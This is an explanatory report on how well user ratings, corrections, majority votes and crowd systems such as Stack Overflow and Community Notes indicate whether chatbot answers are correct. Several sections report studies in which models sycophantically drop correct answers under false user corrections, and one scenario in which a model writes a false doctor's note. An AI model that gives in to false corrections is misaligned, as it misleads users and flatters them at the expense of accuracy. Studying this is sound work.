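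| Ratings used to train the chatbot | Participants' rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, but their ratings differed by more than a point afterwards. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well their decisions had served them. This is strong evidence that waiting can make ratings more informative, at least when the outcome is quick and clear, such as whether a television has 8K resolution.

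Participants who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so if the chatbot had wrongly told them that no television met the requirement, they would not have found out. Outside the study, too, people who reject good advice rarely discover that it was good. A simulated outcome is also only as accurate as the simulator. Simulating the result of a medical diagnosis, for example, would require knowing what was actually wrong with the patient.

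Users learn little from real outcomes when errors rarely cause visible harm. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot to draft a contract clause, and 200 of the clauses are defective. If only 2% of the contracts reach a dispute that would expose a defect, about four users discover the problem. The other 996 have no trouble, although 196 of them also have defective clauses. For a user who has had no trouble, the probability that the clause is sound has risen only from 80% to 80.3% (800/996).

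The users affected by the four failures can be certain that the chatbot was wrong, but they find out too late to protect themselves. The failures also give the company a very imprecise estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong. Even if the company knew that exactly 2% of contracts reached a dispute that would reveal a defect, four failures would be compatible with a defect rate from about 5% to 51%.

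Other outcomes are common but ambiguous. In 1997, *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gave the example of a patient who is well after an unnecessary appendix operation. Conversely, a wisdom tooth can hurt even though it was healthy at the last check-up, so the pain doesn't prove the dentist missed anything.

Suppose a chatbot diagnoses minor illnesses correctly 70% of the time. Within a week, 90% of the people who get the right diagnosis are well, and 80% of those who get the wrong one are too, because most minor illnesses clear up anyway. Outcomes have a t and an f just as verdicts do, and here they are 0.9 and 0.8. Recovery within the week raises the probability that the diagnosis was correct from 70% to only 72%, and failure to recover by then lowers it to 54%. Recovery is weaker evidence here than a thumbs-up in the earlier example, which raised the probability from 70% to 78%.

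A company can learn more from ambiguous outcomes by comparing large groups of users. If a new version of the chatbot made 75% of its diagnoses correctly instead of 70%, the share of users who recovered within a week would rise from 87% to 87.5%. The company would need to know the outcomes of about 70,000 randomly assigned users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to follow up with them systematically, because users who volunteer to report their outcomes may be unrepresentative, like those who leave ratings.

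## What written corrections add to ratings

Users who discover an error sometimes write back to say what it is. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a student who asked for the mean of some scores, got the answer 11, and replied "isnt it 12.167?", which was the right value. Another student pointed to a flaw without supplying a fix, by asking whether an element shared by two sets affected the answer.

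Suppose an answer has ten steps, one of them is wrong, and each step has four plausible replacements. The message "wrong" leaves 40 possible repairs. "Step 6 is wrong" leaves four, and "step 6 should be X" leaves one. A specific correction is also easier to check than a bare "wrong", which offers no replacement to test. If a user corrects a mean, for example, anyone who has the scores can recompute it.

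In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how useful each kind of message is when the user is right. They took 500 difficult questions, such as programming and mathematics problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four flawed versions of each answer by swapping cause and effect, dropping a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a condition. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive users lost its condition, so it would have deleted every user. Gemini also wrote three complaints about each error in the style of a hurried user.

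A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised the flawed answers with or without a complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked each revision against the correct fix.

| Complaint the model received | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
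| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The top and bottom rows cover 2,000 flawed answers, and the middle rows cover 400 each. For the small model, the paper's main text gives 42.7% without a complaint and 77.9% with the fix. These figures don't match the paper's tables, but both sets show a gain of more than 30 percentage points.

The large model fixed most errors when the researchers just asked it to revise the answer. Also telling it the correction cut its failures by about two-thirds, from 13.7% to 4.4%. But the researchers had planted the errors, so every complaint was valid, whereas real users can also complain about correct answers.

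### Finding corrections in chat logs

Companies have far more conversations than people could read, so they need software to find the corrections. The simplest method is to search for phrases. *PersonaForge* (2026) counts a conversation as containing a correction if a later message includes a phrase such as "not right" or "you missed". Its list also includes "error" and "fix", so a request to fix an error in the user's own code would also count as a correction.

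*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* instead uses a language model to copy out each piece of feedback and sort it into one of five categories: repeating or rephrasing a request, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, pointing out an error without a fix, asking for clarification, and expressing approval. One author went through 300 conversations by hand and found 101 pieces of feedback. Only 18 included a correction, and 13 said that something was wrong without correcting it. Rephrased requests (37) and requests for clarification (24) were more common, but they can result from a vague question as well as a wrong answer.

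The software extracted 134 passages, but only 58 matched the author's 101 annotations, so it missed 43. It never used the category for complaints that offer no correction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, improved the instructions by adding examples. The new version still found only 36% of the feedback in conversations where they had labelled every user message. They used GPT-4o-mini, and a current model might do better.

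Software can also misread the user's tone. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model learns from misread reactions. A small model bought products for simulated customers in a simulated online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a separate "reader" model rated as successful. The reader received the customer's request and reaction but not the purchase. Some customers were polite about failures. One wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left without a product, and the reader gave this reaction the top score.

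In three of the five runs, the shopping model almost stopped buying anything after the first night, when it learned from one to three such messages. A larger reader might not have prevented this, because the 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the reader's training data mistook about half of the politely unhappy reactions, and about half of the sarcastic ones, for approval.

Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the customer has given a clear verdict on the result, and scores the reaction only if so. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it misread 1.0% of those in which the customer politely complained or gave up as success, down from 15.8%. It also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70% before. The test favored the new reader because its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the message quoted above.

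For the first two weeks, four of the five runs with the new reader stayed close to the scores from training on true outcomes. They then declined, although few of the attempts they trained on were failures. By day 60 they scored between 9 and 22 out of 100, compared with 62 for training on true outcomes. The reader had accepted only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp could not establish whether this caused the decline.

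Even a perfect reader of users' feedback can't learn from it what the users don't know. Kongsilp also tested the method on simulated customer service, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order correctly. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures.

### Do corrections improve the answers?

Liu and colleagues tested whether real complaints help a model write better answers. They took conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS, in which a user had complained about an answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote one new answer from the question alone and another from the question, the original answer and the complaint. On the LMSYS conversations, a reward model preferred the answer informed by the complaint only 48% of the time even when it could see the complaint, and 19% of the time when it saw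 just the original question.

The researchers then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new answers at a time. They tested both models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the responses. In each cell, the left score comes from training on answers written from the question alone, and the right score from training on answers that also took the complaint into account.

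| Source of complaints and model trained | Short questions | Longer questions |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Complaints raised the score on short questions in three of the four comparisons and lowered it on longer questions in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer questions already contained clear instructions. A model trained to guess what users had left unsaid might follow such instructions less closely.

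Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that model judges hide the benefit of feedback. Besides the planted errors, they studied 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They had first used a model to remove feedback that wouldn't apply to other people with the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. The model kept only 47.9% of the feedback.

With these complaints, the large model resolved 89% of the problems, compared with 70% without them. The small model resolved 53% instead of 26%. Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions side by side, it more often preferred the one written without the complaint. In cases where the complaint made the difference between resolving the problem and not, Gemini preferred the revision that resolved it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

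The planted errors give stronger evidence that model judges miss real fixes, because the researchers knew what was wrong. In the 205 cases that the large model fixed only with help, the judge chose the fixed answer 55% of the time. This may be partly because models are worse at judging errors they can't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it was right in 88% of the cases where it had fixed the same error unaided, and in 72% of those where it had needed the complaint. Style may also have swayed the judges, since revisions written without a complaint made fewer substantive changes.

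The results from real conversations are harder to interpret, because "resolved" there meant that the revision did what the user had asked, whether or not the user was right. A model that has read the complaint has an advantage on that test. Agreement was also low when people checked a sample of these decisions, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct, for example if it rejected a revision that followed a false correction.

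Don-Yehiya and colleagues show convincingly that a model comparing answers side by side can miss a real improvement. This weakens the reward-model comparison by Liu and colleagues, and perhaps the benchmark scores too, since GPT-4 awarded them. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. They show that a true correction helps a model repair the corrected answer, but not that training on many corrections will improve its answers to other questions.

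### When the user's correction is false

Neither study measured how often users' corrections were true. In the first section's example, more than a third of the answers that users rejected were correct, and any factual correction to a correct answer is false. People who write out a correction may know more than those who press a button, so the share of false corrections could be much lower. But that share will rise as systems become more accurate, unless users also get better at judging answers.

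A small number of unjustified complaints can make a reward model much worse. *WildReward* trained one on about 186,000 reactions from chat logs, after correcting the labels of 572 complaints about appropriate refusals. Without that correction, the model's score for recognizing appropriate refusals was 28.5% instead of 90.4%.

False corrections can also mislead a model during the conversation. Giving in to them is a form of sycophancy, which training for approval can encourage. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 200 trivia questions. It got 119 right and 81 wrong, and Tran then replied to the same answers in different ways.

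| User's reply | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

The model fixed 70% of its wrong answers when the user supplied the right one, and abandoned 65% of its right answers when the user supplied a wrong one. It could barely tell true corrections from false ones. Such a model becomes more accurate only if users correct its wrong answers at least about as often as they "correct" its right ones.

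A challenge that offers no answer can still help if the model has room to reconsider. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had small models answer multiple-choice questions and then asked them whether they were sure. Suppose a model with base accuracy p responds to the challenge by repairing a share c of its wrong answers and abandoning a share k of its right ones. Accuracy changes by

(1 − p)c − pk,

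so the challenge helps when p is below c/(c + k).

Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers correct. With up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its reply, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. At those rates, the challenge would raise the accuracy of any model that started below 76%. With a limit of 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy did not improve. Tran's results may look worse partly because Tran asked for brief answers.

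A model's concession isn't evidence that the user was right. Another model in Lee's study, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its longer replies with a phrase such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. Software that counted these concessions as confirmed errors would greatly overstate how often the model had been wrong.

Newer models give in less often. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models in scripted conversations, including one in which a maths teacher insists that 5 × 9 = 54. Models that scored higher on a public capability index gave in less often (a correlation of −0.64 to −0.69). However, most of the conversations were about something other than facts, such as writing a false doctor's note.

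Strong models can still be misled by false corrections, especially ones that come with reasons. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a wrong suggestion to problems in three ways, which reduced performance by 7%, 11% and 34% on average. Some of the best models became highly vulnerable when the suggestion came with a misleading justification written by a model.

Models sometimes change their answers even when no user disagrees. When *Geometric Parrots* (2026) asked models for a final answer without showing them any disagreement, GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned a right answer on 12.8% of items, while Claude Opus 5 almost never did. Without this comparison, researchers can mistake such changes for effects of user pressure.

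A model that resists false corrections may also resist true ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models suggestions that contradicted their answers to multiple-choice questions. Half of the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of them when they came from the user, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 adopted only 27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions to resist the user's opinion also made models less likely to adopt suggestions from reliable sources.

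Models therefore need a way to check a correction, and outside evidence can help. Tran showed four small models a sentence from reference documents after they had repeated a wrong answer. If the sentence contained the right answer, they corrected themselves 67% to 76% of the time, compared with at most 12% if it didn't. But Tran used the known answers to sort the sentences, and a filter without access to those answers repaired few errors.

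## Combining the verdicts of many users

Even if individual users judge answers poorly, their combined verdicts might be accurate. Combining verdicts requires several people to judge the same answer, but chatbots usually write a new answer for each user. The best evidence on combined verdicts therefore comes from experiments and from public websites, where thousands of people can vote on the same text.

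### When a majority is more accurate than one user

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result on majority votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that it applies to a choice between two options, one of them correct, under two conditions. Every voter must have the same chance of being right, above 50%. Voters must also be right or wrong independently, so that learning that one voter is right doesn't change the odds for any other. The majority's accuracy then rises as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

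Suppose five voters are each independently right 70% of the time. The probability that exactly three are right is 31%, exactly four 36%, and all five 17%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 41% of the time. With 101 voters, the majority is almost always right when individual accuracy is 70%, but only about 16% of the time when it is 45%.

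For a majority vote to be reliable, users must be right more than half the time on correct answers and on wrong ones separately. Take the users from the first section, who approve 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 60% of wrong ones (f = 0.6). If 70% of answers are correct, 75% of these users' verdicts are right overall, but only 40% are right on wrong answers. A majority of five such users would approve 99% of correct answers and 68% of wrong ones. An answer approved by that majority would have a 77% chance of being correct, slightly less than the 78% for an answer with a single thumbs-up. With 101 users, the majority would approve nearly everything, so its approval would barely raise the chance that an answer is correct above the original 70%.

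A company that knew t and f could still use the votes. About 90% of users would approve each correct answer and about 60% would approve each wrong one, so the company could accept only answers with at least 78% approval. With 100 independent votes per answer, it would misjudge fewer than one answer in a thousand.

### What shared errors cost

That rule works only if all wrong answers are equally convincing. Suppose instead that 90% of users approve half of the wrong answers and 30% approve the other half. The average is still 60%, but the convincing half now has the same approval rate as the correct answers. The rule therefore accepts that half however many users vote, and only 82% of the accepted answers are correct (0.7/0.85).

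Users make the same errors when voting on the convincing answers because the same thing has misled them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several such causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and a hot room. A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't remove these causes. The entry therefore rejects the idea that huge crowds are infallible. Discussion can add to the problem. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* mentions researchers who found that crowds became less accurate when their members could communicate.

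A simple formula shows how much correlation costs. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance of the average of n votes is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the votes were independent. The n votes are therefore only as precise as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 1,000 votes are worth about ten (1,000/100.9). More votes would hardly help, because the formula never exceeds 1/r, which is also ten.

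Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gives an extreme example. An A/B test randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and measures which version leads to more sales or sign-ups. Dooskin asked 15 practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of running such tests, to pick the winners of 50 past tests with statistically significant results from images of the pages. The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority picked 24 of the 50 winners, one fewer than expected from guessing. They did no better on the choices they felt confident about.

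The practitioners agreed with one another much more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.53. The correlation between their votes was 0.54, which makes 15 experts worth about 1.8 independent ones. Fifteen experts who always knew the winner would agree perfectly and count as only one under the same formula, so a high correlation isn't bad in itself. But these experts' choices were unrelated to the results, so their agreement must have had another source. Dooskin attributes it to shared folk wisdom about what makes a good page.

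AI judges' votes were also correlated. When a model voted 16 times on each test, its votes were worth about two independent ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other (kappa of 0.74) far more than either agreed with the real results (about 0.2).

Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests and has an interest in showing that human experts do badly. Fifty tests are also too few to rule out that the panel had a little skill. The pictures may not have contained enough information to predict the winner, whereas a user judging a recipe or a formula usually has more information. Even so, consensus among the experienced people on this panel was clearly no evidence of correctness.

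### Estimating each rater's reliability

A company could give more weight to reliable users if it knew who they were. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rates without an answer key. The paper applies the method to patient records, where the true value of an entry is often unavailable.

For thumbs ratings, the method can start from the assumption that the majority is right about every answer. It then compares each rater's verdicts with these provisional results to estimate that rater's t and f. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to more discerning raters. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

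Suppose the method estimates that one rater approves 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while two others approve 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. The first rater rejects an answer that the other two approve. The rejection divides the odds that the answer is correct by 18 (0.9/0.05), while each approval multiplies them by only 4/3 (0.8/0.6). If 70% of answers are correct overall, this answer has about a 19% chance of being correct, although a majority vote would accept it.

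The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently of one another. When they share a mistake, it can rate the less reliable raters as more reliable. In a hypothetical case, ten raters judge 100 answers. On 80 of the answers, each rater is independently right 90% of the time. The other 20 concern a subject that six raters misunderstand in the same way, so those six are always wrong on it and the other four are always right. Overall, the six are right on about 72 answers and the four on about 92. But because the six are the majority on the disputed subject, the method estimates that they are right on about 92 and the four on about 72. It therefore gives the four better-informed raters less weight than a simple majority vote would.

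An audit sample can remove this circularity, because it compares raters with established answers instead of with one another. The method also needs each person to rate many answers that others have rated too, and few users do.

### When the minority knows better

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can recover the right answer when the majority is wrong. The rule needs only one question, so it doesn't depend on raters' track records. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

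Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia as a large, historic city in the state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and realize that many people don't. Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes and predict, on average, that 90% will say yes, while the 40 who say no predict that 70% will. The average prediction across all 100 is that 82% will say yes, but only 60% do. "No" is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

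Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve this problem. In the Philadelphia case, people who answered yes and people who answered no were about equally confident, and differed only in their predictions.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items and found that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge questions. The rule also helped with art prices. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals recognized this only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once per person. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

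The rule can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. It probably would not have helped Dooskin's practitioners, since nothing suggests that a minority of them knew the winners. People can also manipulate the result by giving dishonest predictions. A chatbot company would have to ask users a second question, and few users answer even the first.

A company with an audit sample could apply the same idea without asking for predictions. If it found that users normally approve 90% of correct answers, it could treat a 60% approval rate as a warning, even though most users approved.

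### Accepted answers on Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, anyone with a few points of reputation can vote an answer up, and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, compared these verdicts with the security of the code in 1,429 answers. Each answer contained Java security code that also appeared, in similar form, elsewhere on the site. They labelled an answer insecure if it violated any of a list of established rules, for example by using a broken encryption method.

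| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 785 | 644 |
| Accepted by the asker | 297 (38%) | 239 (37%) |
| Average score from votes | 5 | 14 |

Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as among all the answers. Askers accepted secure and insecure answers at almost the same rate (t was practically equal to f), so the accepted mark could not be used to tell them apart. Insecure answers had a higher average score, but a few very popular posts may explain this, because scores did not differ significantly in a rank-based test.

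Security is hard for voters to judge because insecure code often works. When an app connects to a server, it should check a certificate that proves the server's identity. If the check fails, the programmer sees an error. Many answers suggest code that accepts any certificate, which removes the error but lets an attacker impersonate the server. The programmer tests the code, sees that the app connects, and votes for the answer. A secure solution is longer and more complicated, and the programmer doesn't see its advantage until someone attacks.

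Repetition doesn't make such advice more trustworthy. Fischer and colleagues found one group of 32 answers with similar insecure code for these connections. Askers had accepted 13 of them, and 25 had no warning in the answer or its comments. A reader who saw several of these answers might think they confirmed each other independently, but their authors may have copied from the same place.

A contributor's reputation was only slightly more informative. Among answers by "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points, 71 of 208 (34%) were insecure. Users can earn those points for expertise in unrelated subjects.

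Some of the insecure answers were acceptable when people voted for them, before researchers discovered the weakness. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched the site's comments for words such as "deprecated" or "outdated" and found 52,177 answers that someone had apparently called obsolete. A manual check suggested that about three quarters of them really were.

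In 58.4% of cases, the comment pointing out that an answer was obsolete appeared within a day of the answer, so the answer was probably obsolete when it was posted. Users eventually updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers. Askers had accepted 44.1% of the answers that drew such comments, and Zhang and colleagues found no case in which the asker later moved the accepted mark to another answer. An answer can thus keep the votes and accepted mark that recommend it after a comment has explained why it is wrong. The study could count only obsolete answers that someone had noticed, so it doesn't show how many others there were.

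### Agreement across viewpoints on Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, tries to correct for one kind of shared error. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the model behind this decision. In words, it is

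predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Software searches for the values that best fit all the ratings. It estimates raters' viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, using no information about who is on the left or the right, and the estimates closely follow political lines. The basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

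Suppose the overall average is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. If everyone rates a note as helpful, its helpfulness is 0.8, because 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. If only the +1 group finds another note helpful, the ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5. The predicted rating is then 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the +1 group and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the −1 group. The second note stays hidden even if 80% of its raters belong to the +1 group.

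The algorithm discounts agreement that comes from shared politics, but it can't correct for mistakes that people on both sides make, such as trusting a well-written note without opening its source.

Evidence on accuracy is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate. Truong and colleagues cite early research in which community fact-checkers were about as accurate as professionals.

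In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test to health notes, using GPT-4.1 to judge whether each note's source was relevant and whether the note represented it faithfully. Of 634 notes that raters had found helpful, 89% passed the first check and 75% passed both. Two experts then reviewed the 89 notes that failed only the second check and found unsupported claims, misreadings and overgeneralizations. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over accuracy, although they didn't test this explanation directly.

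A note can fail this test and still be true. One note responded to a false claim that the American Heart Association had linked COVID vaccines to heart disease in 90% of vaccinated people. The note failed because its source didn't mention vaccines. So the 75% doesn't contradict the 97%.

Raters' verdicts carried some information, since only 44% of the notes they found unhelpful passed both checks. In the full collection, 2,971 health notes had a helpful verdict and 742 had an unhelpful one. If the samples are representative, raters approved roughly 87% of the notes that would pass and 64% of those that would fail. These rates are close to the t of 0.9 and f of 0.6 in the earlier example, even though the algorithm corrects for politics.

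The requirement for agreement also keeps many good notes hidden. About 88% of the health notes never received a verdict either way. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of the misleading posts that had accurate notes never displayed them.

Truong and colleagues tested how biased raters affect the algorithm by running it on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When each of 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse and uneven as on X, it hid more than 40% in every condition, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes were highly polarized, nearly 80% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

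Sabotage did even more damage. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm published no helpful notes, even though these raters did not coordinate. The system filters out raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but by then the saboteurs had shifted those verdicts. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and do not measure how often this happens on X.

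Software has also been able to propose notes on X since September 2025, though human raters still decide which ones are shown. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human notes.

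Even so, only 13% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human ones. X gave the AI writer access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22 against 51). The algorithm pulls the estimated helpfulness of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness, 0.21 compared with 0.18. Li and Bakker did not check whether the notes were accurate.

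X has also tried notes that an AI model drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the model was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and that helpfulness scores rose most after suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim. These notes still reached helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

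The largest AI note writer now comes from the Community Notes team. Miller and colleagues, who work on that team, report that in June 2026 it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of the ratings. The team trained one of its models on data on which notes people had found helpful, and other models filter out drafts that raters would probably reject. The filtering saves volunteers' time, but if raters on both sides tend to overlook the same errors, the filters will probably miss them too.

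## Using feedback to set a system's stated confidence

Few of a chatbot's answers get ratings from more than one user, so a company can seldom judge an answer by majority vote. It can, however, pool ratings of thousands of different answers that the system gave with similar confidence, and use the share rated correct to adjust the confidence it displays. Users could then use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

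### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, at every level of confidence. The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence and finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

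The Brier score looks at each answer separately. It is the average of

(stated confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence contributes 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower is better on both measures. Here are three systems that all get 70% of their answers right:

| Confidence the system states | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
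|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 25 points | 0.27 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on half its answers (90% of them correct) and 50% on the rest (50% correct) | 0 | 0.17 |

The second system is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers need checking. Users of the third system can tell, and that system has a lower Brier score.

A calibration map corrects a system's stated confidence without changing its answers. One of the simplest is Platt scaling, which Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) use in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. If s is the stated confidence and L is its log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), then

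corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(wL + b)).

The analyst takes a set of answers already labelled correct or wrong and finds the values of w and b that fit the labels best. For an overconfident system, these might be w = 0.5 and b = 0, which would lower a confidence of 95% to about 81% and one of 60% to about 55%. The map keeps the answers in the same order of confidence as long as w is positive, so it could turn the first system in the table into the second but not the third.

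Yeh and colleagues tried four calibration maps on five open models, and Platt scaling consistently worked best. They also had a model rewrite each answer to include a phrase that readers would associate with the corrected confidence, because people find numerical probabilities hard to reason about.

### When approvals replace correctness labels

Labelling answers takes experts or tests, whereas users give their approvals for free. But if a company fits the map to approvals, it gets the probability that users will approve an answer. Call this probability a, and let c be the probability that the answer is correct. Then

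a = ct + (1 − c)f,

where t and f are again the shares of correct and wrong answers that users approve. For the users in the earlier example, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.6, the results are:

| Probability that the answer is correct (c) | Confidence learned from approvals (a) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 100% | 90% |

The map gives 60% confidence to an answer that is certainly wrong. It overstates confidence when the true probability of correctness is below about 86% and understates it above that. If the company then tested the map's calibration against new approvals, it would find no error.

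A company that knows t and f can reverse the calculation:

c = (a − f) / (t − f).

An approval rate of 81% gives (0.81 − 0.6) / 0.3, or 70%, which is correct. Rogan and Gladen used the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers. The company still needs some true labels to measure t and f.

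The formula also needs t and f to stay the same. Suppose f rises from 0.6 to 0.7 without the company noticing, perhaps because training has made wrong answers more convincing. Approval rises from 81% to 84%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 80%, although the true accuracy is still 70%. Even if accuracy had fallen to 68%, the formula would give 79%, and the company would think the system had become much better when it had become worse.

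Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two AI judges marked answers by two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam questions in mathematics and biology. In biology, one judge's t − f was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers but 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Users' error rates can also differ between the systems they rate.

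Dividing by t − f also magnifies random error. An error of one percentage point in the approval rate becomes an error of 3.3 points in the estimated accuracy when t − f is 0.3, and ten points when it is 0.1. If t equals f, as it practically did for accepted answers on Stack Overflow, the approval rate is the same whatever the accuracy, and the formula divides by zero.

Hard questions cause a further problem because users miss more errors on them. Suppose half of a system's questions are easy and half are hard, and users approve 90% of correct answers to both kinds.

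| Questions | Correct answers | Wrong answers approved | Approval rate | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 10% | 82% | 73% |
| Hard | 50% | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| All | 70% | 60% | 81% | 70% |

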